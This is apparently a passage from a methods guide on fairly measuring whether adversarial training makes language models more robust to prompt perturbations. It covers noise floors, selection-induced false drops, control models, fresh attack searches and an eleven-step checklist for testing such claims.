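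Accuracy near 100% affects these measures differently. If the questions are very easy, both models may answer nearly all of them correctly in either version, so absolute and relative drops will be close to zero even if one model would fail much sooner on harder questions. Log-odds magnify differences near 100%. A fall from 99.5% to 99% is five questions in 1,000, but it is about as large in log-odds as a fall from 67% to 50%. A score of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds.

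Weak models look robust because they have little accuracy to lose before they reach chance. On four-option questions, a model that starts at 30% can expect to lose at most 5 points, even if the perturbation reduces it to guessing. That is a relative drop of 17% and a log-odds drop of 0.25. A model that falls from 90% to guessing loses 65 points, which is a relative drop of 72% and a log-odds drop of 3.3. Dividing each model's loss by its original accuracy above chance gives 100% for both, but this measure is very imprecise for a weak model because the divisor is small.

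### The noise floor

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. To measure this noise floor, the developer reruns the original questions with the same settings and counts how many scores flip. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same test of Llama-3.1-8B at temperature zero, 1.3% of its scores flipped, although accuracy changed by only 0.02 points. Changing the hardware or serving software raised the flip rate to between 2.4% and 2.8%. On a different test at a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of scores flipped.

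When answers flip this often, a single changed answer is poor evidence that a perturbation caused the change. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested code-writing models at a temperature of 0.8, using 10 replies to each prompt and comparing how many passed.

Random flips raise the flip rate and lower worst-case accuracy, but they don't lower average accuracy, because on average they turn wrong answers right as often as right answers wrong. Suppose a second clean run of the worked example flips 40 of the standard model's answers and 30 of the other model's. The perturbation flipped 190 and 130, so chance could account for around a fifth of those flips, but it wouldn't explain the 13-point and 7-point drops in accuracy. As a check, the developer can repeat the comparison with the second clean run in place of the perturbed scores. The gap between the two models'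 drops should then be close to zero.

The noise floor and the perturbation effect can be compared only if they are measured in the same units. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) reran 150 software-tool tasks ten times with three models, then tried four harmless changes to the prompts. They report that scores varied 11 to 58 times as much from prompt changes as from reruns. However, they measured rerun variation as the spread of average scores over whole runs, and prompt variation as the spread of differences on single tasks, which is naturally much larger.

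The published correlations between runs can be used to estimate how much results on single tasks vary when the same prompt is rerun. By this estimate, changing the prompt altered results about 5 times as often as rerunning it for Llama-3.1-8B, about 1.7 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and about as often for Llama-3.3-70B.

The right comparison also depends on the claim. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the first result doesn't show that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Likewise, a claim that distractors do more harm than rewording needs a comparison with paraphrases, as well as a rerun.

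Averaging several replies to each prompt reduces the noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one reply to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions.

### How selecting correct answers creates a drop

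Random flips in a model's answers between runs lower average accuracy if the tester keeps only questions that the model answered correctly the first time. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. On the first run it gets about 800 right, and the tester keeps those. On a second run with no perturbation, it gets about 640 of the 800 right, so accuracy on the kept questions falls from 100% to about 80%.

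The model did not change. On the full set, about 160 answers would go from right to wrong and another 160 from wrong to right, so accuracy would stay at 80%. The tester missed the second group by discarding every question the model got wrong on the first run.

The size of this false drop depends on how consistent the model is. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer on each question, then

$$\text{false drop} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

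Testing a model only on questions it answered correctly in a clean run can produce a false drop in accuracy, because some of those answers were lucky guesses that the model may miss the next time. A model that always gets the same 80% of questions right has no false drop, so selection can create a gap between two equally accurate models if one answers more consistently. Selecting only the questions the standard model answered correctly also favours the adversarially trained model, because its own lucky guesses didn't affect the selection. The simplest remedy is to keep every question. If selection is unavoidable, the developer should choose the questions from one clean run and measure both models' clean accuracy on another.

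### Controls for a fair comparison

Even a precisely measured gap may have a cause other than adversarial training. The first control is a third model that gets the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions in their original form. Without it, the gap includes any benefit from extra training on the task, which usually makes adversarial training look better than it is. Liu and colleagues included this control in their study of code-writing models. If ordinary fine-tuning reduced the drop in the worked example from 13 points to 8, only 1 point of the 6-point gap could be attributed to adversarial training.

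The test perturbations should come from a generator that the developer didn't use in training. Otherwise the model may have learned only that generator's style, and the gap will overstate how well it handles other people's wording.

Both models also need to be tested on the same number of variants per question. This matters most for worst-case accuracy, which can fall but never rise as variants are added. Testing the standard model on more variants would therefore exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training, and the reverse would understate it. The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of perturbation. *Brittlebench* reports the largest drop in each group, which gives its six word-level changes more chances to produce a large drop than its three kinds of padding.

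A test that searches for failures must run a new search against each model. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed how misleading reused examples can be. They trained BERT to classify film reviews and used an attack called TextFooler to find word swaps that made it fail. They then retrained the model with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices during training.

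| Model | Original reviews | Examples found on the first model | Fresh search against this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 97.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Retrained, second seed | 96.7% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| Retrained, third seed | 97.1% | 76.2% | 2.5% |

A new seed seems to raise accuracy by 73 points on the reused examples, but the fresh search shows no improvement. Word swaps of this kind often change a text's meaning, so the lowest scores probably overstate the models' weakness, but that can't explain the large gap between results on reused and fresh examples.

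Testing a second model on adversarial examples made against the first also creates a selection effect. The attack keeps only the examples that fool the first model, so the first model does badly on them by design, while the second may get some right. In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023), reused examples fooled the original model 100% of the time by construction, but fooled a version with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, 46.6% of the time.

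Reusing failures found on the standard model exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training. Si and colleagues found that adversarially trained models did well on the reused set but still did poorly under a new search run against them. The searches against the two models should also have the same budget.

Finally, the developer should train several copies of each model with different seeds. The interval of 3.1 to 8.9 points accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for chance in training, so it applies to these two models rather than to the training method. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on one benchmark, models differing only in their training seed produced more significant differences than chance in the questions would explain. If the gap varies by 5 points from one pair of training runs to another, a single 6-point gap is weak evidence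 for the method.

### A checklist for the claim

Suppose we want to check a claim that adversarial training made a model more robust to a particular kind of perturbation. The steps are ordered from checks that need the least compute to those that require more training.

| Step | Result that would overturn the claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Audit the perturbed questions and apply the formula for faulty items. | Faulty items could account for the gap. |
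| 2. Rescore all replies, clean and perturbed, with the same reliable judge. | The gap disappears. |
| 3. Keep every question and rerun the original prompts. | Two clean runs produce a gap as large as the perturbation did. |
| 4. Calculate the difference between the drops for each question, with a 95% interval. | The interval includes zero, which leaves the claim unproven. |
| 5. Compare the models' accuracy on the perturbed questions alone. | The adversarially trained model is no more accurate, so its smaller drop comes from a lower start. |
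| 6. Compare the drops on the scale chosen in advance, then on the others. | The chosen scale favours the standard model. If only another scale does, the claim holds only on the chosen one. |
| 7. Test both models on newly written questions, in original and perturbed form. | The gap disappears, which suggests that it depended on memorised wording. |
| 8. Use an unseen generator and the same number of variants for both models. | The gap appears only with the generator used in training, or only with unequal numbers of variants. |
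| 9. Search for failures afresh against each model, with equal budgets. | The search breaks both models equally often. |
| 10. Train a control model with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. | The control's drop is just as small. |
| 11. Repeat the training with several new seeds. | The average gap is close to zero, or its direction changes from seed to seed. |
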